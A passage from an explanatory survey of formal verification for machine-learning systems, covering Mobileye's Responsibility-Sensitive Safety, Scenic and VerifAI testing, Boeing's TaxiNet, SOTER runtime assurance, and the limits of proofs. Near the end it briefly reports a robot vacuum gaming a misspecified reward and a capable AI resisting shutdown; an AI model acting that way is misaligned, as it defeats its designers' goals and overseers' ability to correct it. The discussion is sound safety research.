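A logical specification is either satisfied or violated, whereas machine learning normally works with cost and reward functions. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommended specification languages that also give a numerical score. For the braking formula, the score could be the smallest value of dist − Δ while the car is moving. With Δ at 2 metres, a closest approach of 2.1 metres scores 0.1, and one of 1.5 metres scores −0.5. A search for failures can then start from a drive that scores 0.1 and look for small changes that lower the score, whereas a result of "satisfied" would not show which changes bring the drive closer to failure.

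Yes-or-no specifications are easier to combine than scores. "Keep your distance and stay in your lane" holds exactly when both parts hold. To add up scores, an engineer must decide how many minutes of delay are equivalent to a metre of clearance, and a bad choice will let a fast enough journey make up for a near miss.

The Berkeley group later pointed to *rulebooks* as a compromise. A rulebook arranges specifications in a hierarchy. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, the car should cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist, and no amount of good lane-keeping makes up for hitting one. People can at least inspect the ranking, but they have to agree on it, and each rule needs its own specification. If the top rule protects people more strictly than objects, the car has to distinguish between them, which raises the question about the pedestrian detector again.

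### Learning the specification

Specification mining infers a likely specification from examples of behaviour. Seshia and colleagues suggested using it to test learned components, where they thought an approximate specification could be enough. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded approaches to a pedestrian crossing, careful drivers always started braking at least 35 metres away. A mining program could propose this as a rule, and a tester could look for situations in which a driverless car brakes later. The Berkeley group later added that a mined specification of a perception component need not be human-readable, and that mining could also infer people's intentions from their demonstrations.

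The mined rules depend heavily on whose behaviour the program observes. If it mines the detector's own outputs, it may learn the detector's faults as rules, and the detector will then pass. If it mines recordings of careful drivers, it learns their habits as well as their obligations, and it learns nothing about events that never occurred in the recordings. If no child ran into the road in any of the 1,000 approaches, the data are consistent with a rule that children never do. A mined rule is useful for finding suspicious cases for an engineer to examine, but a proof that a system satisfies the rule has the same gaps as the examples.

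Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind hoped to use people's feedback to complete a partial specification, though they didn't describe a method. Feedback has an advantage over recordings of drivers because people can judge mistakes that only a machine would make. An engineer could also keep the written requirements, such as a minimum distance, fixed and use feedback to learn matters like courtesy. But people can judge only the behaviour they see, so the specification is weakest for rare events, where a proof would be most valuable.

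### Mobileye's rule for following another car

The most fully developed system-level specification of the period was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers, and calculated that showing this through road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

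Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a car never *cause* a collision. It does not require that the car never be in one, because other vehicles can always hit a car on the road. RSS mathematically interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as "given, not taken", be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

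The rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The formula describes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes at a_max, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. For a response time ρ, the rear car does nothing about it and may even be accelerating at up to a_accel. It then brakes at a_min or harder until it stops.

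Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, a_accel is 2 m/s², a_min is 4 and a_max is 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 metres at its original speed and 1 more because it accelerates. It is now travelling at 22 metres per second and needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

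At 5 metres per second, the same settings give 10.6 metres. A single distance, like Δ in the Berkeley formula, would be either too short for a motorway or so long that it would bring slow traffic to a halt.

Induction over time proves that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The distance must become unsafe before any collision. When it first becomes unsafe, the distance is still just long enough for the rear car to respond as required, so there is no collision before the distance becomes safe again or the rear car stops. The same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the definitions so that these limits never conflict.

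Researchers later tried to express RSS in formal logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the proposal states its rules as equations of motion and not in a logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. It restates them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the rules for movement along the road, called longitudinal rules, prevent collisions. The researchers also translated the verified model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and used the code to check cars in simulation.

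### What the rule assumes about other drivers

The formula assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and a rear car at the legal distance is 5 metres too close. The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. Allowing for infinitely hard braking, as if every car ahead were standing still, would increase the distance to 81.5 metres and make normal traffic impossible.

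Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these parameters. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't determine how hard drivers actually brake. The introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites work that calibrates the model against recordings of ordinary driving, so part of the specification still comes from data.

Hidden road users require a stronger assumption. A child could run out from behind a parked van as a car passes, but a car that allowed for every speed the child might reach would have to slow almost to a standstill. RSS therefore lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't move faster than a set limit. If a child runs out faster than that, the car can hit the child without violating its specification, provided it responds properly as soon as the child is visible.

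### What the rule leaves to perception

The formula uses the real distance, but the rear car has only its own estimate. Suppose it overestimates the gap by 10 metres. It measures 56.5 metres when the real gap is 46.5, so it appears to satisfy the rule. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds exactly as RSS requires, the front car stops 71.5 metres ahead of where the rear car started. The rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop, so it hits the front car at about 9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour). Braking at 4.8 m/s² instead of 4 would have prevented the crash, but according to its measurements the rear car had no need to brake harder.

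Engineers can allow for an error if they know its maximum size. If a sensor never overestimates a distance by more than 10 per cent, requiring a measured gap of at least 62.2 metres guarantees a real gap of at least 56.5 metres. But increasing the required gap doesn't help if the car fails to detect the other vehicle at all.

A small error can also matter a great deal if it changes what the car does. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a car at 30 metres per second approaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. A sideways error of 5 metres is only about 3 per cent of the distance, but it can place the vehicle at the roadside instead of in the lane. The car can carry on if the vehicle is at the roadside, but must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately if it is in the lane. For comfort, they therefore accept a perceived scene if, with high probability, the action it leads to is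 almost as good as the best action in the real scene. This specifies perception by its consequences, much as the Berkeley group wanted. To check it, though, engineers need recordings in which they know the real scene, which again means labelled data.

For safety, they count dangerous situations that the perception system misses and safe ones that it treats as dangerous. They want fewer than one such mistake in a billion hours, but hope to show this with only about 100,000 hours of recordings. Their design uses three perception systems based on different sensors and goes by the majority. If each makes each kind of mistake with probability p per hour, the chance that the majority is wrong in either way is at most

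6cp².

The number c measures how much the systems tend to fail together, and it is 1 if they fail independently. With p at one in 100,000, the bound is 0.6 mistakes per billion hours when c is 1, and the target can be met only if c is below about 1.7.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the systems are nearly independent because their sensors work differently. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. The researchers don't measure c, and 100,000 hours of recordings would not be enough to measure it. Suppose that whenever one system misses a danger, each of the others misses it one time in 100. Then c is 1,000, and misses alone could be 300 times as frequent as the target allows. Yet any two given systems would miss the same danger only once in 10 million hours, so the recordings would probably contain no sign of the problem.

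RSS is most convincing where it needs only distances and speeds with known errors, and where the other driver can do only a few things, as when one car follows another along a motorway. Pedestrians are harder to handle. The rule for a person standing in a residential street sets a margin of only 50 centimetres, based on how quickly people can start moving and stop. The margin for a van is different, and priority also depends on whether the other road user is a car or a person. The car must therefore recognise a pedestrian before it can apply the rule, but RSS does not define what a pedestrian is.

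## What did tests of whole vehicles and aircraft find?

The Berkeley group could not prove that a whole car with a neural network inside it would keep its distance from other objects, so it searched simulations of the car for violations. From 2017 to 2020, the group and its partners used this method on braking systems, a taxiing aircraft and a real driverless car. They also built a framework for keeping a robot safe when nobody can verify its main controller.

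### Which mistakes can cause a crash?

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia studied a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. Radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that range, the car relies on a camera and a neural network, and it enters a warning mode if the network reports an obstacle. The specification is that the car never hits a stationary vehicle in the road.

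The car's starting speed (up to 40 miles per hour) and starting distance (up to 60 metres) are easy to search. The pictures the camera might take are not. The method therefore works out where the pictures matter before looking at any:

1. Replace the network with a perfect detector and simulate many combinations of speed and distance. Some still end in a crash, and no better network could prevent those.
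2. Replace it with a detector that is always wrong, and simulate again.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect detector but unsafe with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call this the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for pictures from this region that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete car with the real network on those pictures. A crash is a counterexample for the whole system.

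For step 4, the researchers described each picture by three numbers: the sideways position of a vehicle on a desert road, its distance, and the brightness of the scene. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 combinations of these numbers. AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road rather than in one of the two lanes, which suggested a gap in its training images.

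One such miss caused a crash when the car started at 25 miles per hour, 40 metres from the obstacle, but the car stopped in time when it started at the same speed from 45 metres. In another test that ended in a crash, moving the obstacle to one side let AlexNet recognise it and the car avoid it. Inception-v3 missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the car uses radar at that distance.

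Dreossi and colleagues also tested a braking system that had to stop for cows. Its network classified 95 per cent of validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images they tried in simulation led to a collision.

Like any falsification, this search could not prove the car safe. The researchers hoped that the same division could one day support a proof, if a verifier could handle both simplified cars and then cover the whole region of uncertainty. A car that is safe both with a detector that is always right and with one that is always wrong is not necessarily safe with every detector in between. A detector that is right half the time might be more dangerous than one that is always wrong, for instance if it makes the car alternate between stopping and moving off.

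### Scenic and VerifAI

In the braking study, the researchers defined by hand how a distance in the simulation corresponded to a picture. *Scenic* (2018), by Fremont, Yue and others at Berkeley, introduced a programming language of the same name that makes this kind of description reusable. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes, and a simulator or video game turns each sampled scene into images.

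Placing a dozen cars at random produces cars that face sideways or overlap. Scenic avoids most of this through default values. For example, these two lines describe a complete scene:

```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

The first car carries the camera. Since the program doesn't specify the car's position or direction, Scenic puts it at a random point on a road, facing the way the traffic flows. The other car is 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side. A user can add hard and soft requirements, much as in control improvisation. Scenic samples scenes and discards those that break a requirement. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) extended the language to road users that move and react. They report that every reasonable program they tried needed at most several hundred attempts and a few seconds per scene.

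Researchers used Scenic to improve a car detector that did badly when one car partly hid another. The detector had been trained on images collected by driving around in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The researchers replaced some of these images with generated ones in which one car partly hid another. The detector became much better at these scenes and no worse at ordinary ones.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit of the same name that gets its scenes from Scenic. The toolkit picks a scene, runs the simulator, and scores how well the system met its specification. It can pick scenes at random, spread them evenly, or use earlier scores to move towards failures. To spread them evenly, it uses Halton sequences. Each value between 0 and 1 is found by writing a counter in binary, reversing its digits and putting them after the point. The counter values 1,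 2, 3 and 4 give ½, ¼, ¾ and ⅛, so each new value falls into a gap left by earlier ones.

VerifAI records the failures in the group's error tables. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. The car's network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Another test varied the conditions for a trained controller that balances a pole on a cart, and the controller failed in 38 of 1,000 configurations.

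### An aircraft that lost the centre line

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. A hand-coded controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing developed TaxiNet for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and required it to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line.

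In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane to look for violations. At first, Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. They later learned the training details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments on it. The published figures come from that copy.

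A Scenic program varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the line, the researchers relaxed the specification to

F[0,10] G (distance from the line ≤ 1.5 metres),

which means that at some moment in the first 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the line, and then stay there. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet managed this 55.2 per cent of the time. In 9.1 per cent of runs it left the runway altogether.

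Plotting the scores against each variable showed when TaxiNet failed. It did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and the painted markings disappear. Its failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain, since the picture was bright and TaxiNet did better under cloud. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moves across the picture after noon. When they reran the afternoon with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped.

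To find out which component caused the failures, the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the specification every time, so the controller was not the cause.

They then trained new networks on images from the Scenic program, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Met the specification | Left the runway |
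|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on random or evenly spread scenes removed the problems with clouds and time of day but not the one at the crossing. After training with extra scenes from the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the line, and it did worse elsewhere. In another attempt, the researchers added 20 per cent more images, all from the crossing, to the random training set and trained the network further. It then met the specification in only 73 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent when they added the same number of random images, so training on a system's failures can evidently make it worse overall.

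VerifAI could also find the problem areas on its own. Its search kept shifting towards starting points that led to failures, and after about 1,200 runs it was choosing points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres 79 per cent of the time.

Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that failing 14 per cent of the time is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though TaxiNet was only a prototype. The percentages also depend on the Scenic program, which made it rain in a third of the scenes and let the aircraft start at up to 30 degrees to the runway. TaxiNet would fail less often at an airport with better weather and straighter approaches, but nobody can work out how much less often from these runs.

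*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes a later attempt to prove properties of a system built around TaxiNet. It models the controller and the aircraft in discrete steps, so a verifier can search the model exhaustively. The network's estimates always lie within the safe range, but the aircraft can still be unsafe because the network can estimate that it is near the line when it is far away.

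### From simulation to a test track

A failure in simulation can depend on the simulator as well as the car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether such failures also happen on a road. They worked at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, with the motoring organisation AAA and the electronics company LG, and built a detailed digital copy of part of the site. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

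In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a violation at the front is nearly a collision, while a violation at the side leaves more room.

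VerifAI simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2 per cent violated the specification. Track testing was far slower, because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers therefore chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

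| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five violations was a collision, in which the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy paused, and then hit it. If every run were independent, a difference this large between the cases that failed in simulation and the rest would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But only two cases had failed in simulation, and repeating them provides little evidence about how often other simulated failures would occur with the real car. Simulation also missed a danger in one case, which passed with a closest distance of 5.85 metres, although the real car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy.

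Replaying the car's data suggested causes for all six violations. In one run, Apollo stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In another, it detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. A better pedestrian detector would probably not have prevented most of these failures, which supports the group's decision to test whole systems.

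The researchers measured the gap between the simulator and the track by recording what the dummy did in four track runs and simulating each run five times with those values. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst disagreement in position or timing. Two paths that differ by a metre at one point, or that are identical but a second apart, have a distance of 1. The distance between the real and simulated paths averaged 5 to 11.

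If engineers could prove that this distance never exceeds some small value, they could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road. A gap of 5 metres is far too large for that. Even ignoring differences in timing, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 metres in reality, and it came within 6 metres in all seven chosen cases. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not to provide guarantees about the real car. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed. The simulator itself was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

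### Switching to a safe controller

Runtime assurance is meant to keep a system safe even though some failures will escape every test. The standard design, called Simplex, has three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the system and can use any component, including a neural network. A second controller is simpler and slower, but has been proven to keep the system safe. A decision module checks the situation at regular intervals and switches to the safe controller when danger is near.

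*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned this design into a programming framework for robots. Suppose a drone's decision module checks every half second whether *any* sequence of commands could make the drone hit something within the next full second. If so, the safe controller takes over. If not, no commands can cause a crash before the next check, and the safe controller will still have half a second to act after it. SOTER hands control back once the drone reaches a safer zone, where no commands could cause a crash within a full second. Earlier designs mostly switched in one direction only.

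Desai and colleagues prove that the system never leaves its safe set if the following conditions hold:

- all three parts run at least as often as the checking interval requires;
- the safe controller keeps the system inside the safe set from every state in that set;
- from the safer zone, no commands can take the system out of the safe set within two intervals.

The only information the proof requires about the advanced controller is a list of the commands it can give, so a developer can retrain its neural network without repeating the proof. The condition on the safe controller is harder to meet than it looks. A drone flying at full speed towards a wall a centimetre away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The safe set must exclude such states, so its definition must include speed as well as position.

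The researchers built a drone that patrols a small city. They protected its flight controller, route planner and battery with separate modules. The battery module lands the drone early enough that it would still have the charge to land even if the advanced controller wasted as much power as possible until the next checks. In a flight around four points, the advanced controller alone took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. The safe controller alone took 24 seconds, and the two combined took 14.

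Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. Safe controllers took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the safe controller soon enough. This broke the theorem's timing condition, so the theorem did not apply. They believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes, but they had not tested one.

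The drone also had an easier task than a car. Its obstacles never moved, it had a map of all of them, and there was no wind. The researchers assumed that its estimates of its own position were accurate within known limits. TaxiNet's estimates did not meet this assumption, and a decision module that relied on them would often have wrongly concluded that the aircraft was safely on the line. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which brought the framework to the widely used Robot Operating System, lists introspective environment modelling among the techniques to combine with it in future.

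### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Scenic. *ScenicRules* (2026) presents a benchmark for driving systems that must satisfy several objectives at once. It includes a program that turns a short description of what each vehicle does and where it is relative to the others into Scenic code.

A more ambitious project, *ScenicProver*, tries to get guarantees from the same kind of simulation. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), who include Seshia and Fremont, note that full verification of such systems "has long been intractable". ScenicProver divides a system into components, each with a contract stating what it guarantees and under what assumptions. It then combines proofs, simulation tests and outside assumptions into a single probability that the whole system meets its specification, and keeps track of the evidence behind it.

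The main example is again emergency braking. The car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, a laser, and a camera with a neural network, and uses the middle of the three values. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three values are accurate, so the middle one is accurate even if the network's estimate is wrong. A user can prove this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and run all the simulated tests under the other conditions.

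Suppose the proof covers 70 per cent of driving. If 3,000 simulated tests of the whole system produce no failures, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails at most 0.1 per cent of the time. If all 3,000 tests cover only the unproved 30 per cent, the 0.1 per cent limit applies to that part alone, so the overall limit falls to 0.03 per cent. Vin and colleagues report that their method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation, for both the braking system and a drone. These probabilities hold for the traffic and weather that the Scenic program describes, as the simulator renders them, and only if the manufacturers' guarantees are true.

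## How much safety would a proof have given?

The two agendas aimed at different kinds of safety. DeepMind's team mostly wanted to prove properties of a single component, such as an image classifier, while the Berkeley group wanted assurance about a whole machine in its operating conditions, such as a car in city traffic. DeepMind's team and several other researchers also had a much more ambitious hope, that verification would help people trust AI systems as they became more general.

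### From one network to general AI

In their 2019 statement, Kohli and colleagues wanted machine learning systems that are "reliably consistent with desired specifications". They argued that a single mistake by an autonomous system could be so consequential that even "very small failure probabilities are unacceptable". A sound proof meets this standard for the property it covers because it rules out every violation within a specified set of inputs. But the property is usually narrow. A proof that a classifier keeps the label "pedestrian" when every pixel changes slightly doesn't show that a car using it will brake.

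Seshia and colleagues cared about properties such as braking in time, but they thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to make driverless cars correct by construction. In 2022 they added that nobody had yet achieved provably safe end-to-end deep reinforcement learning, in which a network turns sensor readings directly into commands.

Researchers have since closed part of this gap. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports substantial progress on controllers that receive only a few numbers, such as position and velocity. A verifier starts with a set of possible positions and velocities, works out which commands the network could give, computes where the machine could be a moment later, and repeats. This doesn't work for a controller that steers by camera, because nobody has a formula for the picture a camera will take from a given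 position. Some verifiers therefore replace the camera with a learned model that generates pictures. Besides the position, earlier models needed an input with no physical meaning. Verifiers had to allow this input a wide range of values, which produced far too many possible pictures. The 2025 paper removes the input, so each position gives exactly one picture. The proof is then about a machine with a simulated camera, and someone still has to show that the real camera behaves enough like the simulated one.

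*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) predates both agendas and had the broadest aims. It set out research that more than 8,000 people had supported by signing an open letter. The goal was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Verification ("Did I build the system right?") was one of four areas of technical work. The others were validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security against manipulation, and human control over a system that turns out to be wrong.

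For the near term, Russell and colleagues wanted safety-critical systems such as driverless cars to be verifiable where possible. They hoped to run AI on verified software such as seL4, and to build it from modules whose individual guarantees could be combined to cover the whole system. Because designers know only part of the environment, they suggested proving that a system acts correctly given the information it has. By that standard, a car acts correctly if it drives on when its sensors wrongly show an empty road.

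Russell and colleagues' long-term aims included verifying systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a program adopts a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will take any action it can prove safe, so the old version must show that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same logic, the old version has to prove that its own logic is reliable. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a sufficiently powerful logic cannot prove its own reliability unless it is inconsistent. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this problem.

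Kohli considered specification the harder problem. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he argued that "you can only verify what you can specify". He was more hopeful about verification. No program can determine in every case whether another program will stop, but engineers now have good tools that settle the question for many programs. He expected similar progress with neural networks.

Systems become harder to specify as they become more general. A limited language is enough to specify a system for one domain, but a general system could face any problem. In Kohli's example, one person tells another that a car is a thing with four wheels. When a child goes past on a four-wheeled scooter, the listener calls the scooter a car, and the speaker explains that a car is bigger and that people sit inside. The correction works because both people already share concepts such as "inside". Kohli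 did not know whether a machine would share them.

Trust also involves more than safety. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists properties that include reliability, privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Wing still considered trustworthy computing a "holy grail" after two decades of work, and thought AI made it harder to reach. Some of these properties conflict, and some may never have a formal definition. She therefore expected verification to cover only what people can formalise, and described formal methods as one approach among many.

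### Safety as part of building the system

Kohli rejected the idea that safety work holds back progress. He compared it to wearing a seat belt on a drive around the world. A driver without one will almost certainly get through the first kilometre, but is much less likely to finish the whole journey than a driver who wears one. Wiblin added, and Kohli agreed, that nobody employs a separate team to stop a bridge from falling down, because staying up is part of what it means to be a bridge.

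This is a good argument for working on failures that would ruin the product. A carmaker whose cars keep hitting pedestrians will lose customers, so it has its own reasons to find the fault. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on other people or appears only after the product has succeeded. A seat belt is a poor comparison for harm to others, because it protects the person who decides to wear it. Bridge builders also agree on what it means for a bridge to stand up, whereas Kohli thought that developers often lacked a clear statement of what their systems should do.

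Wiblin also asked whether some capabilities research should wait until safety work had caught up. Kohli replied that it depended on the context. He said developers could experiment freely with a proof of concept, but should understand how a system behaves before using it where safety is critical.

### What a proof leaves open

A verification theorem has the same form at every level. Russell and colleagues write it as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." In the Berkeley notation, the modelled system S satisfies the requirements Φ if its environment behaves as E allows. Harm is still possible if E or Φ is wrong, if the machine in use differs from S, or if the machine changes after the proof.

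Conventional software shows what such a guarantee is worth. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the proofs here seem to have removed the errors they covered, and the remaining bugs came from what the proofs assumed.

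One of those bugs came from a wrong model of the environment. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a protocol that can deliver a message twice. A late duplicate could overwrite newer data, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself. A car's model would be wrong in the same way if the vehicle ahead braked harder than the model allows. To address this problem, the Berkeley group proposed introspective environment modelling, in which the system monitors its assumptions about the environment as it runs.

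Wing looked at the same problem for learned components. She writes the conventional question as E, M ⊨ P, which asks whether the model M satisfies the property P in the environment E. This suits a whole car, but for a neural network she proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data the network will receive, including data nobody has seen yet. P should not have to hold for every conceivable D, since a network is meant to work only on data the real world produces.

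Someone must then write a description of that data, D, and will probably rely on the same assumptions used to build the network. If the developers assumed that pedestrians are always upright, the detector might miss people lying in the road and D might omit them, yet the proof would still succeed. Wing suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect and then refining it. Either method makes a wrong D less likely, but the guarantee still depends on D being accurate.

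The agendas had less to offer against a wrong specification. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. A verifier could prove that this behavior satisfies the requirement, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. An engineer who notices this mistake can correct it, but a verifier can't check a specification against what people want unless someone has formally written down those wants too.

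Wing shows that the right specification also depends on the task. A driverless car should recognise a dented car as a car, but a system that inspects new cars in a factory needs to notice the dent. The agendas propose specifying whole systems and mining or learning specifications. These methods can reduce specification mistakes but not rule them out.

Even if E and Φ are right, the machine in use may not match the model. In one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, incompatible software libraries could make the verification tool accept incorrect programs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that all the leading neural network verifiers they know of have a related weakness, because the verifiers prove properties of an idealised network and not of the one that runs. Russell and colleagues recommended verified hardware and low-level software,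 and the Berkeley group tested a real car on a track. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. This suggests that engineers with a proof should concentrate their testing on what the proof assumes.

A network that keeps learning creates a similar mismatch, because it soon differs from the verified one. Seshia and colleagues saw two options: account for future changes in advance, or verify again as the system changes. Repeated verification can be slow. With Kaulen's limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking 10,000 images one at a time could take up to 116 days, although the verifier settled most images before the limit. Accounting for changes in advance is easier if the proof doesn't depend on the network, as in runtime assurance.

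### How much risk remains

Let A mean that all the assumptions hold during a given hour. The probability that the system violates its specification in that hour is

P(violation) = P(violation | A) · P(A) + P(violation | not A) · P(not A).

The proof rules out failure when all its assumptions hold. The probability of failure is therefore at most the probability that an assumption is false, and it may be lower because the system may still behave well when an assumption fails.

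Suppose the proof's assumptions hold in each hour of driving with probability 0.999, independently of every other hour. The probability that they hold for 1,000 hours, which is almost three years of driving an hour a day, is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If every lapse could be harmful, the proof leaves up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful lapse in that time.

The proof may still have helped a great deal. If design faults would have caused a violation once every 100 hours without it, the driver would almost certainly have experienced at least one.

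The result also depends on the lapses being independent. If they occur only in storms that each last ten hours, the same average rate means one storm in 10,000 hours, and a car has only about a 10 per cent chance of meeting one in 1,000 hours. But a storm can affect every car in a city at once. Lapses can also be caused deliberately. Kohli warned that either "nature" or an "adversary" will find a system's bugs, and an adversary who discovers how to break an assumption can do so as often as they like.

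Monitoring reduces the risk if it detects a lapse early enough and the system has a safe fallback. The table shows the effect for the same 1,000 hours.

| Lapses detected in time | Fallback works | Maximum chance of a harmful lapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63% |
| 90% | Always | 9.5% |
| 99% | Always | 1% |
| 99% | 95% of the time | 5.8% |

A good monitor therefore makes a large difference, but an unreliable fallback can undo much of the benefit. Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours would be far harder to meet. If lapses occurred once in 1,000 hours and every lapse could be fatal, meeting the target would require the monitor and fallback together to fail no more than once in a million lapses.

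The monitor may also fail at the same moments as the system it protects, for instance when fog blinds the sensors they share. Making it more sensitive causes false alarms. If it raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary hours, the driver would get about ten for every real lapse. The monitor also offers no protection against a wrong specification, since the vacuum cleaner could keep dumping and collecting the same dirt without violating any assumption.

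For a general AI system, nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities in this calculation, because the assumptions would have to cover every setting in which the system might act. Such a system may also lack a safe fallback. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but Russell and colleagues warned that a highly capable system may try to avoid being switched off, since it can't complete its task once off. They therefore called for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction.

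## Why did some alignment researchers want worst-case guarantees?

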